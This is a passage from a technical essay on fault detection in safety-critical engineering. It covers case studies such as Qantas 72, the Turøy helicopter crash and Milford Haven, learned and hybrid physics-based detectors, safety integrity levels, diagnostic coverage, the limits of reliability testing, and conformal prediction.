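A vote can also fail when only one unit is faulty. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false spikes on all flight parameters, while the other two worked normally throughout. Two minutes after the spikes began, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian investigators, the ATSB. The sudden movement injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, 12 of these people seriously,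 according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

The encyclopedia article *Qantas Flight 72* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the faulty unit and a limitation in the computers' software together caused the accident. In "a very rare and specific situation", several spikes from one unit could make the computers command a dive.

In the tank example, a filter can handle single spikes and still fail when they repeat. Suppose the controller ignores any reading that jumps by more than 1, holds the last good value for five steps, and then accepts the next reading without checking it. The filter removes a single spike, but a second spike exactly five steps after the first goes straight to the controller. Tests with only single spikes would miss this failure. If one reading in ten is a spike, each hold has a 10% chance of ending on one, and the chance that at least one gets through over 20 holds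 is 88%.

With three level sensors, the controller could instead use the middle reading. The middle of 2.0, 2.0 and 50 is 2.0, whatever pattern the spikes follow. This would not have helped with the frozen sensors, because the middle of 4.5, 4.5 and 1.5 is 4.5.

### A gear crack that gave no warning

On 29 April 2016, the main rotor of an Airbus EC225 helicopter came off near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people on board. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018) traced the accident to a fatigue fracture in the main rotor gearbox. The crack began at a tiny pit on the surface of one of eight planet gears, which circle a central gear, and grew below the surface until the gear broke.

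The helicopter had two monitoring systems for this gearbox. A chip detector used magnets to catch steel particles in the oil, and a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) analysed vibration. A chip detector relies on a damaged gear shedding metal before it breaks. This crack released only a limited quantity of particles as it grew, and the chip detector gave no warning.

AIN (2016), an aviation news outlet, reported "clear similarities" between the gear that failed in the Turøy crash and the one that failed in a 2009 Super Puma crash. Magnetic sensors to catch debris from a cracking gear were already in use in 2009. Flight Safety Australia's *Planet gears implicated in Norway helicopter crash* adds that the gearbox's designers had not anticipated how the Turøy crack grew.

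AIBN noted that the European certification rules for large helicopters did not specify how well a chip detector has to work, and recommended that EASA add such requirements. EASA then planned a rulemaking task on how manufacturers should demonstrate that chip detectors work as intended, according to *Follow-up of safety recommendations*, which still listed the recommendation as open.

### The trial of learned detection on helicopter gearboxes

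Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had already begun looking for better ways to analyse vibration after an incident in 2002. A Super Puma's gearbox was removed after a chip warning, and inspectors found a large crack in a gear called the bevel pinion. The vibration system had raised no alert. The chip warning was lucky, because this kind of crack does not normally release fragments, but a secondary crack had released one.

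The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) explains why. HUMS reduces each vibration recording to a few condition indicators, such as vibration strength at the frequency at which gear teeth mesh, and compares each with a limit. Several indicators drifted as the pinion cracked. But healthy gearboxes differ so much that only one indicator stood out from the rest of the fleet, and it had been high before the crack too.

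The CAA commissioned GE Aviation to build a learned detector and Bristow Helicopters to try it on its AS332L Super Pumas, older relatives of the EC225. For each component, GE fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the indicators of the whole fleet, so the model also covered combinations of values. Because the recordings contained undetected faults, mostly in the sensors, the program removed the parts of the mixture that did not represent the fleet in general. The detector scored how well each new recording fitted the remaining mixture. One version used the indicators' levels, and another used their changes from that gearbox's past values.

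On the historical recordings, the detector flagged the cracked pinion about 40 hours before the gearbox was removed. This is clearly better than no alert, but it is only one case, and the detector's developers knew about it from the start.

Bristow then used the detector in two trials, and the data went to GE's server every night. The table compares the detector with the existing HUMS limits.

| Trial | Flying hours | HUMS alerts per 100 hours | Learned detector's alerts per 100 hours |
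|---|---|---|---|
| June to November 2006 | 9,951 | 13.9 | 14.9 |
| January to December 2008 | 11,096 | 15.8 | 13.6 |
| Same 2008 data, stricter threshold | 11,096 | – | 5.3 |

The HUMS figure for 2008 is probably too high, because operators could turn on a new filter that suppressed some of those alerts. The stricter threshold cut the learned detector's alerts by more than 60%. The project had 15 newer example cases, 12 from the 2008 trial and three from 2007, and the detector would still have flagged 14 of them at that threshold.

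In the 2006 trial, the learned detector found six problems that HUMS had missed, but five were faults in the monitoring equipment and only one was a possible gearbox fault. It also missed damaged tail rotor bearings that HUMS had flagged. GE later added a model that used only shaft-related indicators, and it flagged the damage. In most of the newer examples where both systems raised alerts, the learned detector gave the earlier and clearer warning.

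Nobody could check most of these findings because Bristow never received any of the reports it requested from the manufacturer on the rejected gearboxes it had returned. The project therefore counted an alert as correct if Bristow judged maintenance necessary and the readings returned to normal afterwards. By that standard, an alert on a healthy gearbox with an unusual vibration would count as correct as easily as an alert on a cracked one.

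The CAA concluded that the method, or an equivalent, would make helicopter gearbox monitoring satisfactory. The CAA's later study, *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data*, extended the method to tail rotors. The manufacturer of the EC225 planned to try its own version in 2012. The trials on Bristow's fleet included no confirmed crack in a planet gear, so they provide little evidence about the fault that caused the Turøy accident.

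### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by the British safety regulator HSE, lists the failings. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The control room displays gave no overview of the process. So many alarms sounded during the emergency that the operators could not respond to them effectively. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

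Operators can deal with limit alarms that come one at a time, but in a large upset one cause pushes many variables past their limits together. Suppose a blocked valve sets off 200 alarms in ten minutes, or one every three seconds. An operator who needs 30 seconds to read, understand and act on each alarm can deal with only 20 in that time. If the alarm that identifies the valve is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the operator has a 90% chance of not reaching it within the ten minutes.

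All 200 of those alarms could be correct, so an alarm flood differs from the false alarms that arise because faults are rare, and raising the thresholds does little to prevent it. Ranking the alarms, suppressing those that follow from another alarm, or showing the operator a summary of the process helps more. HSE classes the excess alarms as a control room design problem.

The faulty valve indication might have been easier to catch. Liquid should flow through an open valve, so if the plant had the flow meters, a balance of the flows in and out would show that a valve was shut, regardless of its position signal.

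### Would a learned detector have done better?

Apart from the cracked pinion, these events provide no test of a learned detector, so the answers here are judgements.

**Faults that occur together.** A network trained on healthy flights could learn how the angle of attack depends on speed, weight and pitch, and would probably have flagged the frozen sensors once the aircraft changed speed. But it would have to predict each vane's angle without using the other two vanes. In healthy recordings, the best predictor of one vane's reading is another vane's reading, so a network given all three would probably learn to compare them, and could then fail as the vote did when two vanes froze. Simpler checks would also have worked, such as a rule that flags a reading that never changes. The weight comparison had already worked and needed only a clearer message.

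A learned detector would also have easily noticed the Qantas spikes, since one unit sent them on every parameter while the other two agreed. But a rule that ignores a unit after several spikes would have been just as effective, and engineers could have tested it more thoroughly. In both cases, the designers needed to anticipate the combination of faults or choose a method that didn't require them to.

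No algorithm can find a fault that leaves no trace in the measurements. A learned detector could have helped at Turøy only if the crack changed the vibration that reached the sensors. Such a change may have been difficult to detect, because the planet gears move around inside the gearbox and a sensor on the casing picks up vibration from all eight at once. A learned detector also would not have caught more metal particles. Better chip detection, which AIBN asked for, seems a more promising remedy for this fault.

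The case for a learned detector is strongest where thresholds caused the failure. The limits on single indicators had to be wide enough for a varied fleet, and the learned model used combinations and trends that those limits ignored. The result for the cracked pinion supports this, although it comes from only one gearbox. A physics-based detector with a threshold adapted to each gearbox might have gained some of the same advantage.

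A learned detector would probably not have helped the overloaded operators at Milford Haven and might have added to their alarms. An emergency is unlike anything in recordings of healthy operation, so nearly every signal would look anomalous. Merging the signals into one score would reduce alarms, but the operators would still need to know which valve to open, and the learned detectors that Fung and colleagues tested usually pointed to the wrong signal first.

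## What is gained by combining the two?

At Perpignan, the vote among the angle sensors failed, but comparing two weight estimates still triggered a message because one estimate did not depend on those sensors. A second check that works differently can catch what the first one misses. Hybrid detectors apply this idea by combining a physical model or expert knowledge with a learned component.

Published results are nearly all favourable. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies that add physical knowledge to machine learning for monitoring machines, and reports consistent gains over conventional baselines. But only two of the 212 detect faults by coupling a separate physical model with a learned one, and both concern lithium-ion batteries. Researchers usually claim benefits that include better generalisation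 and easier interpretation, but the review found too little evidence for some of them.

### Physical residuals with a learned classifier

Physical residuals often can only narrow a fault down to a few candidates. A classifier trained on past faults can narrow these further because it uses the sizes of the residuals as well as the pattern of alarms.

In *Combining model-based diagnosis and data-driven anomaly classifiers for fault isolation*, Jung, Ng and colleagues tested the combination in 2018 on a four-cylinder turbocharged engine following a highway driving cycle. They derived six residuals from a physical model of the engine's air flow and injected faults into four sensors. Three of the faults changed a reading by 20%, and the fourth added 20 degrees to a temperature reading.

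One system that combines the two first runs a CUSUM test on each residual and rejects every fault that could not have caused the alarms. Each remaining candidate has its own one-class classifier, which measures what share of the new samples resembles earlier cases of that fault. Samples that resemble no earlier case count as evidence for an unknown fault. The classifiers rank the candidates but never reject one, because a few recordings cannot cover every form a fault may take.

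In one experiment, the researchers started with no fault data and presented six faults in a row. They assumed that an expert would confirm each fault afterwards, so that its data could train the classifier. The table leaves out combinations of faults.

| Sensor at fault | Candidates left by the physical residuals | Samples matching the true fault | Samples matching no known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
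| 1. Manifold pressure | Manifold pressure | 0% | 100% |
| 2. Intercooler pressure | Manifold or intercooler pressure | 0% | 100% |
| 3. Manifold pressure | Manifold or intercooler pressure | 99% | 1% |
| 4. Intercooler temperature | Manifold pressure or intercooler temperature | 0% | 100% |
| 5. Intercooler pressure | Manifold or intercooler pressure | 61% | 39% |
| 6. Intercooler temperature | Manifold pressure or intercooler temperature | 91% | 9% |

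From the second fault on, the residuals alone always left two candidates. The classifiers ranked the right one first in all three cases where the fault had occurred before. When a fault was new, the system reported it as unknown, but the residuals still limited the search to one or two sensors. A classifier without the physical model could also have reported an unknown fault, but it would not have narrowed the search in this way.

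The model also helped identify double faults. Some residuals cannot respond to a manifold-pressure fault, so in those residuals a double fault that includes it looks like the other fault alone. Jung and colleagues could therefore recognise two pairs of simultaneous faults after training only on single faults. The true pair ranked highest both times, with 63% and 55% of the samples.

The experiment shows what learning added to the physics-based method on this engine. Jung and colleagues did not test a classifier trained directly on the engine's signals, so their results don't show how much the physics helped. They also tested only sensor faults, each at one nominal size.

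Other studies do include a learned baseline. In *Hybrid deep fault detection and isolation* (2019), a network that combined sensor data with the output of a calibrated physical model detected every fault and isolated the cause precisely, while purely learned detectors flagged all the affected signals. According to the paper, part of the gain came from varied operating conditions, and a purely learned detector would probably detect faults about as well on a system that runs more uniformly. Accurate isolation also required a physical model that represented the faults well.

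*Physical-Variable-Informed Deep Learning for Robust Diagnosis in Industrial Fluid Transport Systems* (2026) compares its own network, which combines measured signals with physical variables, with other hybrid, purely learned and "physics-driven" methods. On one of its four datasets, the network classified 96.3% of cases correctly, compared with 92.6% for the best other hybrid, about 90% for the best purely learned method and about 76% for the best "physics-driven" method. The methods with that label may not use residuals derived from equations, so the result is stronger evidence for giving a network physical variables than against conventional physics-based detectors.

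### A learned correction to the equations

When the tank's model used an outflow coefficient of 0.9 instead of the true 0.85, the healthy residual averaged −0.05 times the level. A network trained on healthy recordings can learn this pattern and subtract it. The corrected residual then averages zero at every recorded level, and a leak of 0.1 shifts it by the expected −0.1.

Shi, Gu and colleagues (2009) used this design early on in *A Grey-box Modelling and Its Application in Model-based Fault Detection*, with equations for the dominant behaviour and a neural network for the mismatch. The two battery detectors that Braun and colleagues found use the same design. One, by Firoozi and colleagues, learns the voltage and temperature errors of an electrochemical model from fault-free charging cycles and can detect smaller faults than the physical model alone. The other, by Zhang and colleagues,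 corrects a Kalman filter with a network trained on healthy data and detects internal short circuits with fewer false alarms.

A correction learned in one set of conditions works less well in others. *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026) measured how well a model predicts the motion of a real four-rotor drone, and *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning* (2024) did the same for a nonlinear system driven by inputs of different sizes. Neither study tested fault detection, but prediction error limits how low a detector's threshold can be set.

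| Test | Error, equations only | Error, with learned correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drone position, flights similar to the training data | 0.097 m | 0.067 m |
| Drone position, unfamiliar flights | 0.114 m | 0.093 m |
| Nonlinear system, medium inputs | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Nonlinear system, large inputs | close to 90% | close to 90% |

The correction cut the drone's error by 31% on familiar flights and by 18% on unfamiliar ones. For the nonlinear system, the equations were so inadequate at large inputs that the correction did not help. The researchers in that study had deliberately restricted the learned part so that it could not replace the physics.

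A neural network sometimes adds little to a good physical model. In *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* (2025), a physical model and a corrected version of it predicted a tiny drone's motion more accurately than two purely learned networks.

### Networks that follow the equations

Engineers who know which variables influence each other, but not by how much, can still use that knowledge to choose a network's inputs. The tank's water balance links the next level to the present level and the pump input, so a network that predicts sensor 1 should receive only sensor 1's last reading and the pump input. If it also received sensor 2's reading, it would probably rely on that reading, because two sensors on one tank nearly always agree. A fault in sensor 2 would then disturb the prediction for sensor 1, and engineers could no longer tell from the residuals which sensor was faulty.

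Jung (2020) applied this design to the engine in *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks*, basing the networks' structure on the engine's equations and training them on fault-free data. The resulting residuals responded only weakly to some faults.

A later Linköping study, *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, trains several networks for each residual on the same healthy data. If their predictions differ too much, the detector treats the conditions as unfamiliar and draws no conclusion. Otherwise, it compares the residual with a threshold that widens when the networks predict more noise. The researchers tested these additions on a simulated pair of water tanks, the system that doses urea into a heavy truck's exhaust, and the LiU-ICE benchmark engine. Each cell gives the share of healthy samples that caused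 an alarm, followed by the share of faulty samples that did not.

| System | Fixed threshold only | With both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Two tanks | 4.3%, 14.2% | 1.2%, 16.8% |
| Truck exhaust | 15.0%, 36.5% | 3.7%, 50.9% |
| Engine | 2.5%, 34.6% | 0.5%, 38.4% |

False alarms fell by 72% to 80%, but the detector missed more faulty samples, especially on the truck, where the faults were clogged pipes and filters. A clog lasts for many samples, so a detector that misses half of them may still catch more than half of the faults. The extra misses are hard to avoid because faults produce unfamiliar readings, and a rule that ignores unfamiliar readings will ignore some faults. At 20 engine samples per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% means about six false alarms a minute, so even the better version needs further filtering.

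Choosing the inputs doesn't guarantee that the network learns the right relation between them. One residual for the two tanks kept raising alarms for a blockage that should not have affected it, because the network had learned a correlation in the healthy data instead of the physical dynamics. The study suggests adding recordings of the blockage to the training data for that residual alone, since the blockage doesn't affect the part of the system it monitors. This would help, but it gives up the design's main advantage, which is that it needs no fault data.

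### Two detectors and one alarm

Engineers can also leave both detectors as they are and combine their alarms. Suppose each misses 5% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of checks of a healthy system. If an alarm from either counts as a detection and their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of faults. But the false-alarm rate nearly doubles, to 1.99%.

For a fair comparison, a pair of detectors should have the same false-alarm rate as a single detector. In this example, two residuals have independent, normally distributed noise, and a fault shifts each by 4.6 standard deviations. With a threshold of three standard deviations, one detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.27% and misses the fault on 5% of checks. The table gives the miss rate for three ways of combining the residuals, with thresholds set to keep the false-alarm rate at 0.27%.

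| Rule | Missed, if both residuals respond to the fault | Missed, if only one responds |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector can raise the alarm | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| Both must agree | 0.7% | 95% |
| Average the two residuals, then apply one threshold | 0.02% | 39% |

Averaging is by far the best rule when both residuals respond, but it is poor when only one does. Often only one responds in a hybrid, because the detectors are combined to cover different faults. For example, the tank's settled sensor bias hardly moves the parity residual but clearly raises SPE in PCA. Letting either detector raise the alarm sacrifices little performance in both cases.

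All of this depends on the detectors making independent errors, which detectors on the same machine rarely do. If a level sensor freezes, a physical residual and a network that both read it receive the same wrong number. Suppose 3% of all faults leave no trace in the sensors that the two detectors share. Both will miss those faults, and even if their other misses are independent, the pair will miss 3.04% of all faults, about 12 times the 0.25% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. Jung's engine residuals had a related weakness because the engine has few sensors and most of the residuals shared most of their equations. Networks trained on the same healthy recordings also tend to miss the same faults.

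An engineer with enough recorded faults can check whether the two detectors miss faults independently. Among 300 faults, two independent detectors that each miss 5% would both miss about one, while the pair with the shared blind spot would both miss about nine. Without fault records, it is safer to assume that the pair misses as many faults as the better detector alone.

Detectors that isolate faults can also contradict each other. Jung and Krysander, in *Assumption-based Design of Hybrid Diagnosis Systems*, cite a comparison by Ghosh and colleagues in which majority voting worked well when all the methods were about equally good, while methods that weigh the evidence, such as Bayesian ones, did better when quality varied. Jung and Krysander advise letting a detector reject a fault only when its design justifies this. For example, if a physical residual cannot respond to a fault in sensor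 2, that fault can be rejected as the sole cause of the residual's alarm, provided the alarm is not false. A classifier trained on only three examples of a fault can rank how likely that fault is relative to others, but it should not rule the fault out.

### How a hybrid can do worse than its parts

An error in the equation can carry over into the learned part. Suppose engineers train a network to fit the tank's data but penalise it for departing from the equation. The data imply an outflow coefficient of 0.85, but the equation uses 0.9. If the two are weighted equally, the network learns 0.875, and at level 4 its residual averages −0.1 even when the tank is healthy, as it would with a leak. A network trained on the data alone would not have this error. *Effective Dimensionality as an Operator Invariant for Physics-Preserving Constraint Adaptation* (2026) derives the general trade-off, in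 which adding physics to the training makes the result less sensitive to noise but adds a bias that comes entirely from the error in the physics.

Training a physics-informed neural network doesn't necessarily reveal that its equations have the wrong coefficients. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, trained networks to solve equations with deliberately wrong coefficients. In one fluid-flow problem, coefficient errors of 5% to 100% changed the solution by 26% to 71%, but the training loss stayed within the normal variation between runs. In some other problems, the loss did rise.

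They propose a check that recovers the coefficient from the finished network. For the tank, the equation becomes A − aB = 0, where A = h(k+1) − 0.5u(k) and B = h(k). The coefficient that best fits the network's own predictions is

a = Σ AB / Σ B²

summed over many time steps. If the network's documentation gives 0.9 and this formula gives 0.85, somebody has made a mistake. On one test equation, the check wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct networks and caught every error of 2% or more. But it only compares the network with its documentation. If the documentation has the wrong coefficient for the real tank, the check will find nothing.

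The opposite problem is a learned part so flexible that it absorbs the fault. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) warns that a neural network can fit all the variation in the data whatever the physical parameters are, which leaves the physical model unused. In a detector, the risk depends on the network's inputs. If the tank's correction were the average of the last 20 residuals, it would absorb even a sudden leak within 20 steps, much as the running average absorbed a slow one.

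Engineers can prevent this by limiting what the correction may learn. *Mechanism-Guided Residual Lifting and Control Consistent Modeling for Pneumatic Drying Processes* (2025) removes constant and linear trends from the error before fitting the learned part, which then handles only fast, local effects. In the tank, a steady leak would stay visible. But the correction would also no longer remove a steady model error, so the engineer would have to fix the 0.9 in the equation itself.

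A hybrid also has two parts to maintain, and updating one can make the other wrong. Suppose the tank's detector combines an incorrect coefficient of 0.9 with a learned correction of −0.05 times the level. An engineer later measures the outflow properly and changes the coefficient to 0.85 but leaves the correction in place. The healthy residual now averages +0.1 at level 2, an error as large as the one the correction was meant to remove. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) recommends re-estimating a few physical parameters if the equations still have the right form, and retraining the learned correction if the equations are systematically off. Retraining the network's internal representation generally takes the most data and computation, so it makes sense only when that representation no longer fits.

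A language model could make the model-based half less work to write and update, by drafting rules, a fault tree or a simulation model from manuals and drawings. An engineer would still have to find the draft's omissions, which are harder to spot than its errors. For example, the fault tree for the tank running dry looks complete even without the power supply that both pumps share. Engineers can use recordings of normal operation to check whether a drafted rule raises false alarms, but not to find which faults the rules leave out. A company could estimate how much the drafts leave out by having the language model draft trees for systems whose trees engineers have already checked, and counting the missing combinations of failures.

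## What evidence does a safety-critical detector need?

Engineers can get evidence about a detector before anyone relies on it by counting the failures that a drafted fault tree leaves out. Regulators and independent assessors ask for such evidence where a missed fault could kill people. They need more of it when more of the plant's safety depends on the detector, so one that shuts down a reactor needs far more evidence than one that advises a mechanic.

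### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the safety provided by active electronic systems, such as automatic shutdowns. Its general standard is IEC 61508, and several industries have their own versions, including IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for cars. According to the lecture notes *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), designers following the general standard estimate how much risk each safety function has to remove, then assign the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a range for how often the function may fail dangerously, which means not acting when it should.

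| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the tank's control system would overfill the tank once in ten years if nothing intervened. A separate shutdown that fails one time in 200, which is within SIL 2, would reduce this to one overflow in 2,000 years.

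These numbers don't cover some failures, particularly those caused by mistakes in the specification or design. A higher level therefore also brings stricter rules on how engineers design, program and review the function.

### What diagnostic coverage changes

Fault detectors enter these calculations through diagnostic coverage, the share of a component's dangerous failure rate that the diagnostics detect. If the dangerous failure rate is λ_D and the coverage is DC, the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices is

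λ_DU = (1 − DC) × λ_D

Suppose the level sensor in the tank's shutdown system fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Technicians test it fully once a year, and the detector stops the pump if it finds a fault between tests. A failure that the detector misses stays hidden for half a year on average. The chance that the sensor has failed when it is needed is therefore about λ_DU × 4,380 hours, where λ_DU is the rate of dangerous failures that the detector misses.

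| Coverage | Undetected dangerous failures per year, in 1,000 sensors | Chance that the sensor is dead when needed | Highest level allowed for a single complex sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88 | 4.4% | Not allowed |
| 60% | 35 | 1.8% | SIL 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.44% | SIL 2 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 0.044% | SIL 3 |

The last column comes from a separate rule in IEC 61508 for devices whose failures engineers cannot fully predict, which includes most devices with software. The rule limits the level according to the share of all failures that are either safe or detected, which equals the coverage in this example because every failure is dangerous. The standard includes this rule because designers can be too optimistic about failure rates.

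ISO 26262 uses coverage in a similar way. Its annex on hardware diagnostics grades coverage as low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%), according to the Chinese-language explainer *汽车电子功能安全标准ISO26262解析(七)*. Chip designers then use the coverage to compute the standard's hardware safety metrics, as New Electronics' *Hardware progress* describes.

A detector's coverage counts each kind of failure in proportion to how often it happens, so it can differ from the detector's score in a test. Suppose 70% of a sensor's dangerous failures are slow drifts, 20% are frozen readings and 10% are lost signals. A detector that finds 40% of the drifts and all of the other failures has a coverage of 58%, but it would score 80% in a laboratory test with equal numbers of each kind.

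Speed also matters. Lundteigen notes that a detected failure counts only if the system moves to its safe state or somebody fixes the fault soon enough, given the time available to respond to a dangerous event. A detector that takes a week to find a frozen sensor adds little to the coverage of a tank's shutdown system, which might be needed before then.

### How many faults a test needs

The figures of about 30 faults for a 90% detection rate and 300 for 99% are based on the chance of detecting every fault in a test. A detector with a true detection rate of p catches n independent faults in a row with probability pⁿ. At a 90% detection rate, the chance of catching 29 in a row is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, so an engineer who sees such a run can claim a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Claiming 99% requires a run of 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

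| Detection rate to show, at 95% confidence | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A detector also has to perform much better than claimed to have a fair chance of passing. One that catches 95% of faults would detect 29 in a row only 23% of the time. To pass the 299-fault test nine times out of ten, a detector would need to miss only about 0.035% of faults.

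The calculation assumes that the faults are independent and resemble the ones the detector will meet. A thousand windows cut from the recording of one damaged bearing count as only one fault. The fleet of 200 pumps would take about seven and a half years to produce 299 bearing faults. Sensors that fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours would need about 30 million hours of operation to produce as many faults.

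Exida, a certification company, suggests the same amount of field experience, from at least ten different applications, before a manufacturer relies on a product's history instead of the rule in the coverage table. Lundteigen calculates that 1,000 devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate it, and warns that a software or hardware upgrade can invalidate the earlier data. Retraining a network is such an upgrade, so a detector that is retrained every month may never accumulate enough history.

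Engineers can collect evidence faster by causing faults on purpose. A company that opened a drain valve on each of its 25 tanks once a month would collect data on 300 leaks a year. Those tests would give good evidence of how well a detector finds drain-valve leaks of the sizes the company chose, but weaker evidence about cracked welds.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

The highest SILs would take impossibly long to demonstrate through failure-free operation alone. If a system runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, its failure rate is below 3/T per hour with 95% confidence. The table uses this rule to show the hours needed for the upper limit of each SIL and for one failure in a billion hours, the strictest kind of target for aircraft.

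| Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | One system | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability such software needs, however cleverly it is designed. Their example is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, which means a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Running 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years on average.

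One shortcut is to fix each bug as testing reveals it and extrapolate from the improvement. Data on six real programs showed that finding the last bug that must be fixed to reach the target reliability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. Each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, so the testing time grows faster than the reliability.

The other shortcut is to have three teams write separate versions and take a majority vote of the outputs. Suppose each version is wrong once in a million executions and runs once a second. If the errors are independent, the vote fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%, and testing cannot determine the actual chance. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting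 a century would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, joint errors were far more common than independence predicts.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception in theory. A program that receives one input a day, and that a computer can test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. This would be hard to apply to a detector that judges a gearbox once per flight, because the test would need more than 400 million different inputs with known correct answers.

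Their argument concerns extreme reliability and doesn't rule out testing at lower levels. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly finds that only "relatively modest" levels can be justified scientifically. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) shows that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The table supports both papers, since a fleet of 1,000 can demonstrate SIL 1 or SIL 2 in months if nobody changes the software during that time, but SIL 4 would take decades.

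### What a physical model adds

An engineer with a physical model can calculate a detection rate instead of counting detected faults. In the tank, a leak of 0.4 per step shifts the parity residual by −0.4 at every level and pump setting. With a threshold of 0.2 and residual noise of 0.067, the detector raises an alarm on about 99.8% of checks. The calculated rate is the same under untested operating conditions and higher for larger leaks. Counting would require 299 leaks, and one tank with a fault every 10,000 hours would take about 340 years to produce them.

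Instead of those leaks, the calculation relies on the assumptions that the outflow coefficient is 0.9, the noise is normal, a leak removes a fixed amount of water, the sensor works, and the program computes the formula correctly. If limescale had raised the true coefficient to 0.95, the same leak at level 4 would shift the residual by only −0.2, and the detector would miss it on about half the checks.

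Some of these assumptions are easy to test. A few hours of varied recordings are enough to estimate the coefficient, and mathematical proof can show that the program matches its specification. The assumption that the list of faults is complete is much harder to check. Detectors missed the frozen sensors at Perpignan and the cracked gear at Turøy, and in both cases the designers had expected other faults. Butler and Finelli's argument also applies to the software of a physics-based detector. They conclude that for extreme reliability, the choice between methods must rest on extrapolation or on reasoning that no experiment can confirm. A physical model makes that reasoning explicit, so other engineers can criticise it line by line. A neural network usually offers nothing comparable for inputs far from its training data.

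### Conformal prediction

One statistical method does give learned detectors a mathematical guarantee, though only on false alarms. Conformal prediction works with any detector that outputs an anomaly score. The engineer collects n healthy scores from data that the detector was not trained on and sorts them from lowest to highest. If α is the acceptable false-alarm rate, the threshold is the score in position

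k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

If a new healthy score comes from the same conditions as the n old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most α. With 999 healthy scores and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, and ten of the 1,000 equally likely places are above it.

The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the noise or the quality of the network. But a small α requires a lot of data, as it does for any threshold set from healthy scores. Limiting the tank's detector to one false alarm in 10,000 hours would take 10,000 hours of healthy recordings.

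The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 999 calibration scores, the real false-alarm rate of a particular threshold will be between 0.5% and 1.6% about nine times out of ten.

The main condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the old and new scores would not change their joint probability. Independent readings from an unchanging machine satisfy this condition, but readings from a real plant often don't, because noise is correlated from one second to the next and machines wear. If the tank's coefficient changed enough to move the average residual by one standard deviation, a threshold calibrated for 1% false alarms would produce 5.8%.

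Some versions keep adjusting the threshold so that the long-run alarm rate stays at α even when conditions change. Their weakness, as with any adaptive baseline, is that a lasting fault also raises the alarm rate, and the method then raises the threshold until the alarms mostly stop.

Conformal prediction's 1% limit on false alarms does not limit missed faults. A detector that output random numbers would meet the limit and catch only 1% of faults. If the engineer has recorded faults, the same method can be used to limit missed faults instead. With 99 recorded faults and the threshold set at their lowest score, the next fault has a 1% chance of being missed, on average. There is still a 37% chance that this particular threshold misses more than 1% of faults, so 299 recorded faults are needed to claim with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1%. Both guarantees require the new fault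 to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, so they don't cover kinds of fault that nobody has recorded.

### The rules for learned components

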